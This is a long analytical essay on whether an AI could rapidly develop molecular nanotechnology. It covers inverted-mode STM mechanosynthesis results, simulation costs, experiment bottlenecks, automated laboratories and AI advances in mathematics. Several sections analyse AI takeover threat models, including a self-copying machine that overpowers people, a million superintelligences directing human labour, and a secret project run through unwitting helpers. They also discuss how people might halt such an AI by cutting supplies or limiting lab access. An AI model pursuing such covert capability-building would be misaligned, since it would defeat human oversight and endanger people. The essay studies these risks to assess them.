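Work resumed at CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa whose researchers include Freitas and Merkle. The Canadian government and the Canadian Bank Note Company paid for it. In August 2025, *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* introduced molecules that stand on a silicon surface and hold up a small reactive group made of a carbon atom and two hydrogens.

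CBN's main advance was to reverse the usual arrangement of a scanning tunneling microscope. The microscope normally moves a sharp tip over a surface and measures the tiny current between them, but researchers seldom know exactly which atoms are at the end of the tip. CBN replaced the tip with a flat silicon crystal and scattered upright molecules over the surface opposite. Each molecule acts as a tip of known structure, and researchers build on the flat crystal.

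To place carbon, the researchers pick a molecule that is standing properly and use a voltage to remove the iodine atom that caps it, exposing a reactive pair of carbon atoms. They line the molecule up with the target, turn the voltage off, and bring the two surfaces together. If nothing happens, they try again a twentieth of a nanometer closer. Then they use a fresh molecule to inspect the result.

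In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) first used the method to pull single hydrogen atoms off silicon, succeeding in 27 of 28 trials. Moriarty had asked for the same step on diamond.

Five months later, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, added material. They coated the silicon with hydrogen, removed two hydrogen atoms wherever they wanted carbon to go, and left a carbon pair at each gap. With nine pairs, they drew an X of 18 atoms. They also placed a second pair on top of the first, which produced a chain of four carbon atoms that nobody had reported before. To make two such chains side by side, they needed four steps:

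| Step | Successes |
|---|---|
| Place a carbon pair | 184 of 197 (93%) |
| Place another pair beside it | 71 of 73 (97%) |
| Extend one pair into a chain of four | 45 of 49 (92%) |
| Extend the other pair | 27 of 32 (84%) |

If the steps are independent, all four succeed about 70% of the time. This is excellent for a new kind of chemistry but far too unreliable for building a machine. Drexler's 3,500-atom gear would take 1,750 steps if each added two atoms. If each step succeeded 93% of the time, the chance of finishing without a mistake would be about 1 in 10⁵⁵. A 50% chance would require a failure rate of no more than about one step in 2,500, unless the builder could find and repair mistakes during construction.

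*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) showed how much the tool's design matters. On bare silicon, CBN's usual tool left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts (54%). It often pulled a silicon atom out of the surface instead. By the company's calculations, the carbon's bond to the tool had a strength of 5.21 electron volts and its new bond to the silicon 5.18, so neither was clearly weaker.

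The researchers then shortened the tool's legs and replaced its germanium atom with carbon. The replacement raised the strength of the first bond to 5.49 electron volts. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 163 trials and never left its carbon behind. Of these trials, 100 were at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, and the rest were near absolute zero. With no failures in 163 trials, the true failure rate could still be almost 2%. The researchers used the tool to remove about ten atoms in the shape of an L. One removal left a loose silicon atom on the surface, and they picked it up in a further step, which is a simple form of error correction.

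### What the experiments settle

Biostasis concludes that Smalley's two problems are design problems, at least in these limited systems. The newsletter has a stake in the question, because its readers hope that molecular machines will one day repair frozen patients, but its conclusion looks right. CBN's tools hold carbon, carry it to a chosen place and release it, and changing the tool can reverse which bond breaks. Smalley's objection is therefore no longer a general reason why mechanosynthesis must fail.

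The results do less to answer Jones's objections. CBN works in a near-perfect vacuum and extreme cold, where there is no water and very little thermal jiggling. Cooling a tool from room temperature to 4 kelvin makes it about nine times steadier, according to the formula for σ. The experiments don't test his worries about friction either, because nothing the company has built moves.

The experiments also leave out much of what a factory would have to do. Each tool is a single molecule that can make only one transfer, whereas Drexler's tools would reload and repeat the operation a million times a second. The longest carbon chain has four atoms. Hackaday's *Mechanosynthesis Of Atomic Carbon Structures Using Inverted-Mode STM* (2026) calls the carbon work another step toward advanced nanotechnology, but not yet a molecular assembler. According to Biostasis, CBN next plans to transfer carbon groups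 that include hydrogen. Because such a group can have two different ends, the tool would have to control its orientation as well as its position. The company has filed patents and keeps its underlying data as intellectual property, which will make it harder for other laboratories to build on the work.

Some other companies use similar language for different technologies. In October 2026, Atomic Machines revealed what it calls a Matter Compiler, after spending part of $250 million from investors on it. The Vanguard USA's *Atomic Machines exits stealth with $250M and a fast relay* reports that its smallest features are a few microns, or many thousands of atoms, wide. *ATLANT 3D Scales Atomic-Level Additive Manufacturing for Chips and AI* explains that ATLANT 3D sells a machine that lays down extremely thin layers of material for chip research. Neither company's machine presses single molecules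 into place.

Biology and ordinary chemistry have achieved some parts of the proposal that mechanosynthesis has not:

| Part of the proposal | What exists | What exists only in calculations, simulations or patents |
|---|---|---|
| Placing reactive molecules mechanically | Carbon pairs on cold silicon | The same operation on diamond; tools that reload |
| Building stiff parts | Short carbon chains attached to silicon | Gears, shells and other solid diamondoid parts |
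| Moving parts | Protein motors; synthetic axles and lifts, which earned a Nobel Prize in 2016 | The 3,500-atom gear and the 2,596-atom arm |
| Running many devices in parallel | Ribosomes in cells | Arrays of stiff tools |
| Self-copying | Living cells | Any factory that doesn't depend on biology |

A British team has also made a molecular arm that picks up another molecule, swings it across and sets it down. Changes in acidity power the arm, so it isn't mechanosynthesis, but it suggests that chemists could get some of the same results by gentler methods.

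### How weak a machine could still be dangerous

In the comments on titotal's post, Daniel Kokotajlo gave about an 80% chance that a self-copying diamondoid factory is possible in principle. titotal gave at most 10%, because a single unworkable step would rule it out. Both were about 95% confident that a self-copying machine could be more impressive than existing life if it could be made of any material, though titotal added that nobody knows how much more. Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence soon, still gave only a 5% chance that an extremely powerful nanofactory would appear and be made of diamondoid.

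These numbers are guesses, but their agreement matters more than their difference. If diamond machines turn out to be unworkable, Yudkowsky's argument depends on some other machine that can overpower people and then replace them in building and repairing the AI's computers.

Neither job requires Drexler's speeds. A machine weighing a trillionth of a gram, about as much as a small bacterium, would need 80 doublings to reach a million tons. At one doubling an hour, this would take a little over three days. Ordinary algae, doubling every 20 hours, would take 67 days, and the fastest known strain, which doubles in just over two hours, would take about a week. Real algae never get that far because they run out of light and nutrients, and other organisms eat them. A designed machine would face some of the same limits, but cells already copy themselves quickly enough for the argument.

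Cells' limited versatility is a bigger problem. An AI might design an improved cell that harmed people without using diamond, but RAND's objections about isolated survivors and failing power supplies would then apply. No known cell can build a power station or a computer chip. Smalley's point about water still matters here, because an AI would need steel and crystalline silicon, among other things.

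A diamondoid factory that worked only in a sealed vacuum, on chemicals that people delivered, might make superb computers and robots, but people could stop it by cutting off its supplies. An AI that controlled such a factory would have a great industrial advantage. Over months or years it might turn that advantage into power, as a country with better factories might, but it could not use the factory to win suddenly and in secret.

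The threshold argument therefore depends on a system between these two machines, one that can gather its own materials outdoors, as algae do, and also make or maintain the hard, dry equipment that an AI runs on. Modified organisms might collect the materials and a protected factory use them. Nothing in known physics rules this out, but nobody has produced a design detailed enough to test. Drexler considers the physics of atomically precise manufacturing straightforward, but he writes in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* that the path to it is long, leading from engineered proteins through several generations of materials and devices, each of which would have to be developed before work on the next could start.

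## Whether thinking can replace experiments

If chemistry allows such a system, an AI would still have to find out how to build it. If it could do that by thinking alone, it could go from a first idea to a working machine in days, and the only people involved might be a few who filled an order without knowing its purpose. But if the work takes thousands of experiments, the AI would need instruments, suppliers, staff and time, and people would have many more chances to notice. Because a design is not a threat until someone can make it work, the nanosystem mark depends more on whether thinking can replace experiments than on any other question.

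### The case for fewer and faster tests

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that even very fast minds would sometimes have to wait. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page of their book's online supplement, describes a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to twelve minutes, but choosing the groceries still takes an hour, so the whole trip is only two and a half times as fast.

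They think research is more forgiving than shopping, because a researcher can often substitute thought for tests. A better reasoner might:

- notice that existing observations already contain the answer;
- find a quicker test that is just as reliable;
- run many quick, unreliable tests at once in place of one slow, reliable one;
- test many things in one complicated experiment and untangle the results afterwards;
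- build equipment that does the experiments faster;
- build a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is right, and skip the test.

Some of these methods have clear limits. Averaging *n* independent tests shrinks the random error by a factor of √*n*, so a hundred tests that are each ten times less precise than a good one can match it. But averaging doesn't remove a flaw that every test shares. Designing for every guess also quickly takes more work, because the designer has to cover every combination of guesses. Ten guesses about one part make ten cases, but ten guesses about each of five parts make 100,000.

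The historical examples on the page only partly support the argument. People expected the Human Genome Project to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years with better methods and equipment. These improvements removed the bottleneck, but only after about eleven years of work.

Yudkowsky and Soares also point to Einstein. Astronomers tested general relativity against new data from a 1919 eclipse, but careful physicists already had good reason to believe it, because it explained a shift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong. This shows how much a good reasoner can get from a few old observations. However, Einstein was looking for a general law, whereas a designer of molecular machines already knows the relevant physical laws and needs to work out what they imply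 for one particular arrangement of thousands of atoms.

### Why simulation is so expensive

Physicists have known the equation that governs electrons in molecules since 1926. The trouble is solving it, because every electron affects every other. To store the exact state of *N* electrons on a grid with *K* points in each direction, a computer needs about

*K*^(3*N*) numbers

The smallest repeating unit of table salt has 28 electrons. Storing their joint wave function on a coarse grid, with ten points for each of an electron's three coordinates, would take 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

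Physicists therefore use approximations. The cost of one common method grows roughly as *N*³, and the cost of a more accurate one as *N*⁴. Suppose a supercomputer needs a minute to treat 100 electrons by the cheaper method and 100 minutes by the better one:

| Electrons | Cheaper method (*N*³) | Better method (*N*⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

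In one published comparison, even the better method was off by about 8% on the band gap of diamond, a basic electrical property of a very simple crystal. For these reasons, titotal tells readers not to expect advances in theory to make experiments unnecessary.

An entrepreneur whose company is trying to build Drexler's kind of nanotechnology made a similar argument in an online discussion. The entrepreneur said that existing programs are nowhere near precise enough to find movements that would reliably build diamond, and that simulations of such reactions that use little computing power have made very exact predictions that then failed in the laboratory. A precise enough method, the entrepreneur said, would need an amount of computation that grows as *N*⁷, and could handle nothing bigger than helium.

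The remark about helium is an exaggeration, since chemists regularly use an *N*⁷ method on small molecules, but the scaling is a real obstacle. A million times as much computing power would let an *N*³ method handle 100 times as many electrons, but an *N*⁷ method only about seven times as many.

Chemists can get around this by tuning a faster program until it matches laboratory results, but they have almost no such results for reactions on diamond. The entrepreneur contrasts this with protein folding, where AlphaFold's developers could train it on a public database of measured structures, which now holds hundreds of thousands. An AI might invent a fast new program for diamond chemistry just by thinking, but it would have trouble telling whether the program was right.

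Machine-learned models of chemistry have the same weakness. Several groups have trained programs to imitate slow quantum calculations with a small fraction of the computation. The entrepreneur was impressed by one that was trained only on crystals and still worked well on liquids and gases. But a model trained on approximate calculations also reproduces their errors, and only measurements can show how large those errors are in an unfamiliar kind of chemistry.

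However, an AI could look for a few reactions whose outcomes are easy to predict, and build only with those. CBN Nano Technologies' experiments on silicon give this idea some support. The company's usual tool left its carbon behind only about half the time. It had two competing bonds whose calculated strengths differed by about as much as the error chemists expect from very good calculations. For the redesigned tool, which behaved the same way in every trial, the difference was about ten times as large.

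Calculation can therefore guide a design well when the designer leaves a wide margin. But CBN still needed the trials to learn whether its margin was wide enough, and someone designing a whole factory may not find such a margin for every step.

Another participant in the same discussion imagined 10,000 of the best scientists and engineers with perfect memories and a billion years to think. They could use 10³⁰ computer operations but couldn't run any interesting experiments. This participant gave them perhaps a 40% chance of working out how to build nanotechnology. The entrepreneur gave them no chance, and compared the task to guessing how many fingers someone is holding up behind their back. That comparison seems too harsh, because the laws of physics determine how molecules react, but not how many fingers a person chooses to hold up. The team would know those laws, but might not have enough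 computing power to apply them.

### The arithmetic of waiting

Suppose a share *s* of a project's time goes to waiting for experiments, the rest goes to thinking, and thinking becomes *k* times as fast. Then

speed-up = 1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*) ÷ *k*)

For the shopping trip, *s* is 1/3 and *k* is 10, so the speed-up is 2.5. As with Thorstad's slow steps, the speed-up has a ceiling of 1 ÷ *s*, however large *k* becomes.

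In 2023, titotal guessed that factories like Drexler's were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if anyone could build them at all. Nobody has measured *s* for this field, so the value of one half used here is only an illustration. If an AI thinks 10,000 times as fast as people, the speed-up is just under 2, and the 60 years become about 30. An even faster AI would save at most about one more day.

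The answer changes completely if the experiments get faster too. If the AI runs *m* of them at once, and none has to wait for another, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ (*s* ÷ *m* + (1 − *s*) ÷ *k*)

With *k* at 10,000, titotal's 60 years become:

| Share of time spent on experiments (illustrative) | Experiments at today's pace | 10 times the pace | 100 times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 54 years | 5.4 years | 6 to 7 months |
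| 50% | 30 years | 3 years | 4 months |
| 10% | 6 years | 7 months | 24 days |

Faster experiments matter far more here than faster thought. Needing fewer experiments would have the same effect as running them faster, so if better reasoning made 90% of them unnecessary, the middle column would apply without any new laboratories.

But experiments often depend on one another, because researchers need the results of one round to decide what to try in the next. A project then takes at least the number of rounds multiplied by the time each round takes, however many laboratories work on it. One hundred rounds would take over eight years at a month each, about two years at a week each, and a little over three months at a day each.

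The 60 years is a rough guess about a very small field, and more money could speed up that field without any AI. CBN has already revived a line of research that titotal considered nearly dead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will produce a century of technological progress in a decade once it can meaningfully substitute for human researchers. A tenfold speed-up would turn 60 years into six. By the first formula, that is possible only if experiments take up less than a tenth of the time, so a field that depends heavily on experiments would also need faster or fewer experiments.

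### What titotal and Kokotajlo disagree about

In the comments on titotal's post, Kokotajlo argued that the important question was whether a million superintelligences could build a nanofactory within a few years, not how fast humans do research. If they needed ten years, he said, they would probably have better ways to take over.

Leaving diamond aside, Kokotajlo and titotal both thought that some self-copying machine better than existing life was possible, and that a galaxy full of superintelligences could build it within a million years. They disagreed about what AIs could do on one planet in a few years. Kokotajlo put the chance that a million superintelligences would succeed at roughly 50%, and called this a wild guess. titotal guessed that they would fail.

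Kokotajlo reasoned that nobody knows how many more experiments, simulations and insights the job needs, so estimates should range over many powers of ten. For example, suppose the job needs between one and a trillion times as much research as people have done so far, with each power of ten equally likely. AIs that could do a million times as much would have a 50% chance of success. If slow laboratories limited them to a hundred times as much, their chance would fall to about 17%.

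titotal expected experiments to be the bottleneck, because laboratory work would go at a human pace if the AIs relied on people to do it. To replace those people, titotal thought, the AIs would first need a specialized automated laboratory, which people would have to help build and which would probably take more than a few years. Kokotajlo thought a million superintelligences might build one in less than a year and would need a few years at most. Until then, he thought, people could do the physical work while the AIs directed every movement.

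titotal also doubted that so many AIs would cooperate, or that nobody would warn the outside world. Kokotajlo had assumed "an obedient human nation of servants", and agreed that working in secret would probably be significantly harder. This is a large concession for the purposes of Yudkowsky's story. A million superintelligences in charge of a nation have already gone a long way toward taking over, and their success would tell us little about one AI with an internet connection and a few unwitting helpers.

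### Starting with proteins

An AI could avoid the hardest chemistry by starting with materials that are easier to make. In the same comments, Yudkowsky wrote that he now mostly talks about "covalently bonded" bacteria, because people who hear "diamondoid" focus on the lack of any known way to build diamond mechanically. Another commenter warned that softer machines may be no easier to design, because without stiff parts each step succeeds only some of the time, and the machine needs ways to repair and recycle its parts.

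Drexler proposed starting with proteins in 1981, but progress was disappointing for about forty years because proteins were so hard to design. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, he argues that AI has removed this obstacle. He expects design to be the bottleneck at every later stage too, so the speed of progress would depend on AI. He also thinks existing programs can easily model the moving parts of molecular machines. The entrepreneur agrees about large, rigid, slow-moving parts, since a designer can simulate them without following every electron, but would disagree with Drexler about the reactions that make the parts.

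Protein design has improved a great deal. *SeedProteo* (2025), from the Chinese company ByteDance, describes an AI that designs binders, which are proteins that stick to a chosen target. The researchers made some of its designs for two medical targets, and 70% to 80% of those designs worked, with some sticking extremely tightly.

A 75% success rate is excellent for a single protein, but if a machine needed twenty different proteins, and each design had an independent 75% chance of working, all twenty would work on the first try only about 0.3% of the time. If the designer made five versions of each protein and tested all hundred at once, the chance of finding at least one good version of every protein would be 98%. No realistic improvement in design could achieve that without testing. The designer would still need more rounds of tests to find out whether the parts work together.

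Most designs never reach a laboratory. *From Surfaces to Volumes* (2026) tested several design programs on a set of difficult targets and counted how many designs passed a computer's checks. Of the best program's designs, 19.9% passed, compared with about 15% for an earlier program. These rates can't be compared with ByteDance's, because the targets were different and nobody made the proteins. Such checks save laboratory time by discarding weak designs, but a design that passes may still fail in the laboratory.

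Sticking to a target is also one of the simpler things a protein can do. A protein that builds something has to hold its materials, bring them together, let go of the product and repeat this thousands of times. Researchers would still have to test each generation of machines, even if Drexler is right that design limits how quickly each generation can be developed.

### What automated laboratories have achieved

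Researchers can now test whether laboratories can run much faster than people. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes a project in which GPT-5 chose ingredients for mixtures that make proteins outside living cells. Robots at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks prepared the mixtures and measured the results. After six rounds and more than 36,000 different mixtures, the cost of making one protein was 40% below the best earlier result. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* also reports a 27% rise in yield. Michael Jewett, the Stanford bioengineer whose laboratory had set the earlier record, called the work "a pretty big deal" in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

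The whole run took six months, according to R&D World, or about a month per round. GPT-5 presumably spent very little of that time thinking, so a much faster model would not have finished much sooner unless it needed fewer rounds.

The project might well have needed fewer tests if GPT-5 had started with a computer, a web browser and the relevant papers. OpenAI reports that the model improved markedly once it had them. Many of its next proposals immediately beat the earlier record for small volumes, and it took three rounds and two months to set the new one. That supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that better use of existing knowledge reduces the number of experiments needed. Still, the project needed tens of thousands of tests to improve a process that biologists already understood fairly well. It covered only one protein, and people had to handle the ingredients and improve the procedures.

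Other laboratories work in much shorter rounds. Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف* describes PoLARIS, an American system that ran 120 experiments in 12 hours to make tiny crystals shine more brightly. After scientists chose the ingredients and the goal, the system mixed the ingredients in small moving droplets, measured the light from each sample and used the result to choose the next recipe. Each round took six minutes, so 100 rounds would take ten hours. The length of a round therefore depends greatly on what the researchers are making and measuring.

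The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, mixes and bakes powders to make new inorganic materials. It works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026). But the robots can't always recover when a rack jams or a sample spills. When they fail at night, a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix the problem remotely.

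The A-Lab has also had trouble interpreting its results. According to Chemistry World, its researchers reported in 2023 that it had made 41 new compounds in 17 days out of 58 it attempted, or 71%. Outside chemists questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims. The researchers later withdrew four compounds because X-ray measurements alone could not show that they were present, and another because it was already in the AI's training data. That leaves about 36 successes out of 57. More experiments would not have revealed the mistake, because the laboratory judged them all the same way.

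At Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, an AI connected to laboratory robots studies yeast. It produced 1,933 hypotheses about 16 amino acids, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments*, but the researchers tested hypotheses about only five of those amino acids. The system made some discoveries; for example, it found a substance that partly protects yeast from formic acid. People still did some of the physical work, and two of the researchers told Wik (2026), in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, that such systems will for now assist scientists rather than replace them.

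The physical work can be harder to automate than the planning. AutoLabs turns plain-language requests into instructions for a robot. R&D World reports that it loaded its instructions correctly every time for four of five test experiments, but the robot could fully carry out only two.

These results weaken titotal's assumption that laboratories run at human speed. If researchers could study diamond chemistry at the A-Lab's pace, the right-hand column of the table of years would apply. But heating powder in an oven is much easier to automate than CBN's work, which takes place in a near-perfect vacuum, under a microscope, with tools that each make a single transfer. People also built, supplied and repaired every one of these laboratories. An AI that needed such a laboratory for a secret project would have to explain the laboratory's purpose to those people.

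### Whether an AI could learn the work without doing it

An AI might be unable to do this research well until it has had practice. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that people and AIs get good at most things only by doing them, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need for practice. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Reed expects AIs that improve themselves inside a data center to keep getting better at tests without becoming equally good at the work the tests are meant to measure.

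In one programming benchmark, for instance, the software's maintainers would have rejected almost half of the code that automatic graders accepted, according to Reed. For most other jobs, the internet contains descriptions and advice but few records of someone doing the work step by step. Reed compares training an AI on such material to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. A more efficient learner would get more out of each example, but it would still need examples.

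An AI can read *Nanosystems* and decades of papers about molecular manufacturing, but almost nobody has built any of the machinery, so there are very few records of what goes wrong when people try to build it.

Reed's reason for thinking that simulations can't fill the gap is mainly about markets, and it applies less well to molecules. Customers reveal what they want by what they buy, so nobody can know how they will respond to a new product until a company offers it. Molecules follow known laws, much as the pieces in a board game follow known rules. But a computer can apply the laws of chemistry only slowly or approximately, so practice in simulation would help an AI with molecules much less than it helped AlphaZero with Go, though probably more than it would help with running a company.

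AIs may not lack practice for long, either. Reed concludes that they will have to learn out in the economy, and companies are already connecting them to laboratories. Projects like Ginkgo's produce records of experiments that later models could learn from. If Reed is right, an AI that had never worked with laboratories would design nanosystems poorly however well it reasoned, and people could slow its progress by limiting its access to laboratories.

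### Estimating how hard the technology is

Many people who expect rapid progress don't address these questions. In a passage that Epoch AI quotes, Cotra imagines a vast population of superhuman AIs that invent technologies and build better successors. She expects them to develop molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel near the speed of light "a year or two into this process."

Epoch AI replied in July 2026 that this claim has two parts. The first, which Epoch AI finds quite plausible, is that automating AI research would soon produce AIs far better than human experts. The second is that enough such AIs could build these technologies within a couple of years. That depends on how hard the technologies are to build, which almost nobody has tried to estimate. Epoch AI therefore wants researchers to take one technology at a time, set their assumptions about the AIs, including their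 number and speed, and then estimate the time or resources needed.

One objection is that nobody can predict how a superintelligence would develop nanotechnology. Epoch AI answers that researchers can start by considering AIs that are only as good as the best human experts. If a billion of those could develop nanotechnology in a few years, a billion smarter ones surely could too. If they probably could not, researchers could at least focus the debate on which extra abilities would be needed.

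Epoch AI cites Konstantin Tsiolkovsky against another objection, that such forecasts never work. He calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuel rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. Epoch AI admits that it picked successful examples. Tsiolkovsky showed only that such a rocket was possible, as Drexler tried to do for molecular machines. He did not show how long it would take to build one, which is harder to estimate and is what matters for Cotra's claim.

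A simple estimate of how long AIs would need to build a nanosystem adds the time to build the laboratories to the time for all the rounds of experiments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the laboratories took a year and that Drexler's path took five generations of machines, with twenty rounds each. At a day per round, the AIs would need about fifteen months, and Cotra would be right. At a week per round, they would need almost three years, and she would be somewhat too optimistic. At a month per round, they would need more than nine years.

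Epoch AI could think of only one person, Damon Binder, who had publicly made the kind of estimate it wants. He designed a simple solar power system that an economy with plenty of robot labor could build, and found that it could double in size within weeks.

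## Evidence on how far ability can rise above the human level

Estimates like these can start with AIs that only match the best human experts, but Yudkowsky's argument depends on AIs that are much better. Nobody can yet measure how much better an AI could be at designing nanosystems, because no human is good at it. Researchers can instead examine how far AI has surpassed the best people in other fields and whether it has stopped improving.

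How AI compares with humans varies greatly by task. AI surpassed human champions at board games years ago, and in 2026 it solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for generations. But that autumn, the best models were still worse than experienced researchers at choosing between research proposals.

### Games and the ceiling of a task

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue became the first computer to beat a reigning world chess champion in a match. Magnus Carlsen has since reached 2,882, the highest rating of any human player, while the strongest programs have ratings above 3,600. These ratings come from different lists, so the gap is approximate, but if it were truly 700 points, Carlsen would be expected to score fewer than two points in a hundred games against such a program.

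Go programs passed the human level without slowing down. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) described a program that learned only by playing against itself. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten Lee. A larger version trained for forty days reached an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the version that beat Lee.

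Chess programs have a different problem, which is that they keep drawing. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) had AlphaZero play chess against itself. With one second per move, about 88% of the games were draws. With a minute per move, about 98% were. Suppose a perfect player drew 98% of its games against AlphaZero and won the rest. It would score 51%, which gives it a rating lead of only

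400 × log₁₀(0.51 ÷ 0.49) ≈ 7 points

A perfect chess player's rating would be a poor measure of its intelligence, because chess limits how well anyone can play. The same is true of noughts and crosses, where a careful child can draw every game against a superintelligence. When scores in a field level off, the AI may have reached its limit, or the task may leave no room for improvement. One way to find out is to make the task harder. Organizers of computer chess championships start games from unbalanced openings, and programs that seemed equal begin to beat each other again.

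Tests for language models show the same ceiling effect. ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI into unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules it has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% when the surrounding software preserved its reasoning between steps, and 62.7% in the standard setup, where it keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. That puts it above an ordinary person, but 99.9% is too close to the maximum score to show how it compares with the best person.

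Scores can also rise quickly once a model is good enough to play at all. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that in six months the best models went from struggling at the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty.

A program can be far better than people on average and still have a weakness they can exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent only to beat KataGo, a leading Go program. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although it played so oddly that human amateurs could beat it. A strong human player could learn the opponent's main trick and beat KataGo without a computer's help. An AI that tried to take over would face people looking for such weaknesses, although they would have far fewer chances to practice.

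### Mathematics in 2026

In July 2026 Noahpinion reported that an AI had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in algebra. In September OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. On October 6 the company announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a step toward the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. AI has helped solve hundreds of long-standing problems since September, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

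The Riemann hypothesis itself followed on November 20. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that, apart from some well-understood cases, every zero of a certain function has a real part of ½. The zeros determine how the primes are spread out. If Riemann was right, the number of primes below *x* never differs from a standard estimate by much more than √*x* × log *x*.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with an internal version of Claude. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Reading it at one line a second without sleeping would take a person about 200 days, but independent groups confirmed it in a day. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two separate tools first confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's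 files was the Riemann hypothesis, and that other programs then checked the proof.

James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medalist, pointed out that no human yet fully understands the proof. Jonathan Keating, another Oxford mathematician, found that the quasi-Riemann proof combined many ideas that people had already considered. At first glance, he thought the full proof used completely different ideas. If he is right, AI has done more than search more patiently than people through ideas they already had.

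It is harder to say how far above people this puts AI. Alpöge has said that Claude often "outpaced" him and that some of its advances went beyond his own command of the mathematics, but he steered the project toward a promising approach. Alessandro Maria Masullo may also have proved the result, without using AI. News of his 900-page draft proof, which he had shown to other mathematicians months earlier, came out on the day of the announcement. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that mathematicians are still working through it. If Masullo's proof is correct, AI's advantage on this problem is mainly speed. But no mathematician has ever contributed to so many major results in so many areas within a few months.

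Two weeks later, OpenAI released six papers and a Lean proof showing that the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is false. MeteoWeb's *OpenAI scuote la matematica* (2026) explains that mathematicians compare shapes by two standards. Two shapes are the same by the looser standard if someone could stretch one into the other without tearing or gluing. The stricter standard also forbids creases and corners. An exotic sphere matches an ordinary sphere only by the looser standard. John Milnor found exotic spheres in seven dimensions in 1956, but nobody had known whether four dimensions had any.

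OpenAI's Lean proof shows that exotic four-dimensional spheres exist, and the papers argue that there are infinitely many. The main paper uses Khovanov homology, a calculation from the 1990s that gives different results for the new spaces and the ordinary sphere. IT之家's *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想，六篇论文 465 页数学证明仍待独立验证* reports that the six papers total about 465 pages, and that the Lean proof takes a different route and covers only the existence of exotic spheres, not their number.

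Ciprian Manolescu, a Stanford mathematician, said that the work contains new ideas and also builds on his own. According to 72news.ru's *OpenAI заявила об опровержении гипотезы Пуанкаре* (2026), Alpöge had reached similar results and chose not to publish them. Two rival companies getting similar results at about the same time suggests that neither was just lucky.

AI performance in mathematics shows no sign of leveling off, and mathematics, unlike chess, always has harder problems. This is therefore the best evidence that people are far below the limit of what a mind can do, at least on problems whose answers a computer can check.

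Yudkowsky thinks it is evidence of more than that. Understanding AI quotes him calling the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and comparing the announcement to a private company revealing a huge stock of enriched uranium. In Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, an imaginary AI turns the solar system into computers to solve the same problem. The real proof needed far less computing power. It came earlier than many people expected, and no global catastrophe has followed. Understanding AI also says the ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and code.

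### Why a cheap check helps so much

A mathematician who can check answers automatically can afford to be wrong nearly every time. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts works is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a more than 99% chance of solving it at least once in 5,000 attempts. An automatic checker then picks out the right answer, however many wrong ones there are. Developers can also use the checker in training, by having a model attempt huge numbers of problems and rewarding it when it succeeds. No person has to judge the work, so human judgment doesn't limit what the model can learn.

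Results on physics problems with definite answers are similar. *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026) describes 50 unpublished problems that would each take a leading expert almost a day. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them, at an average cost of less than $3 per problem. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, and the weakest of the five models solved 21. None of the models solved the one problem Astra missed, which was partly ambiguous.

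The physicists had at first marked several of Astra's correct answers wrong, then checked and found that the mistakes were their own. They could correct the marks because the problems had definite answers. In a field without definite answers, graders would probably have kept believing the model was wrong.

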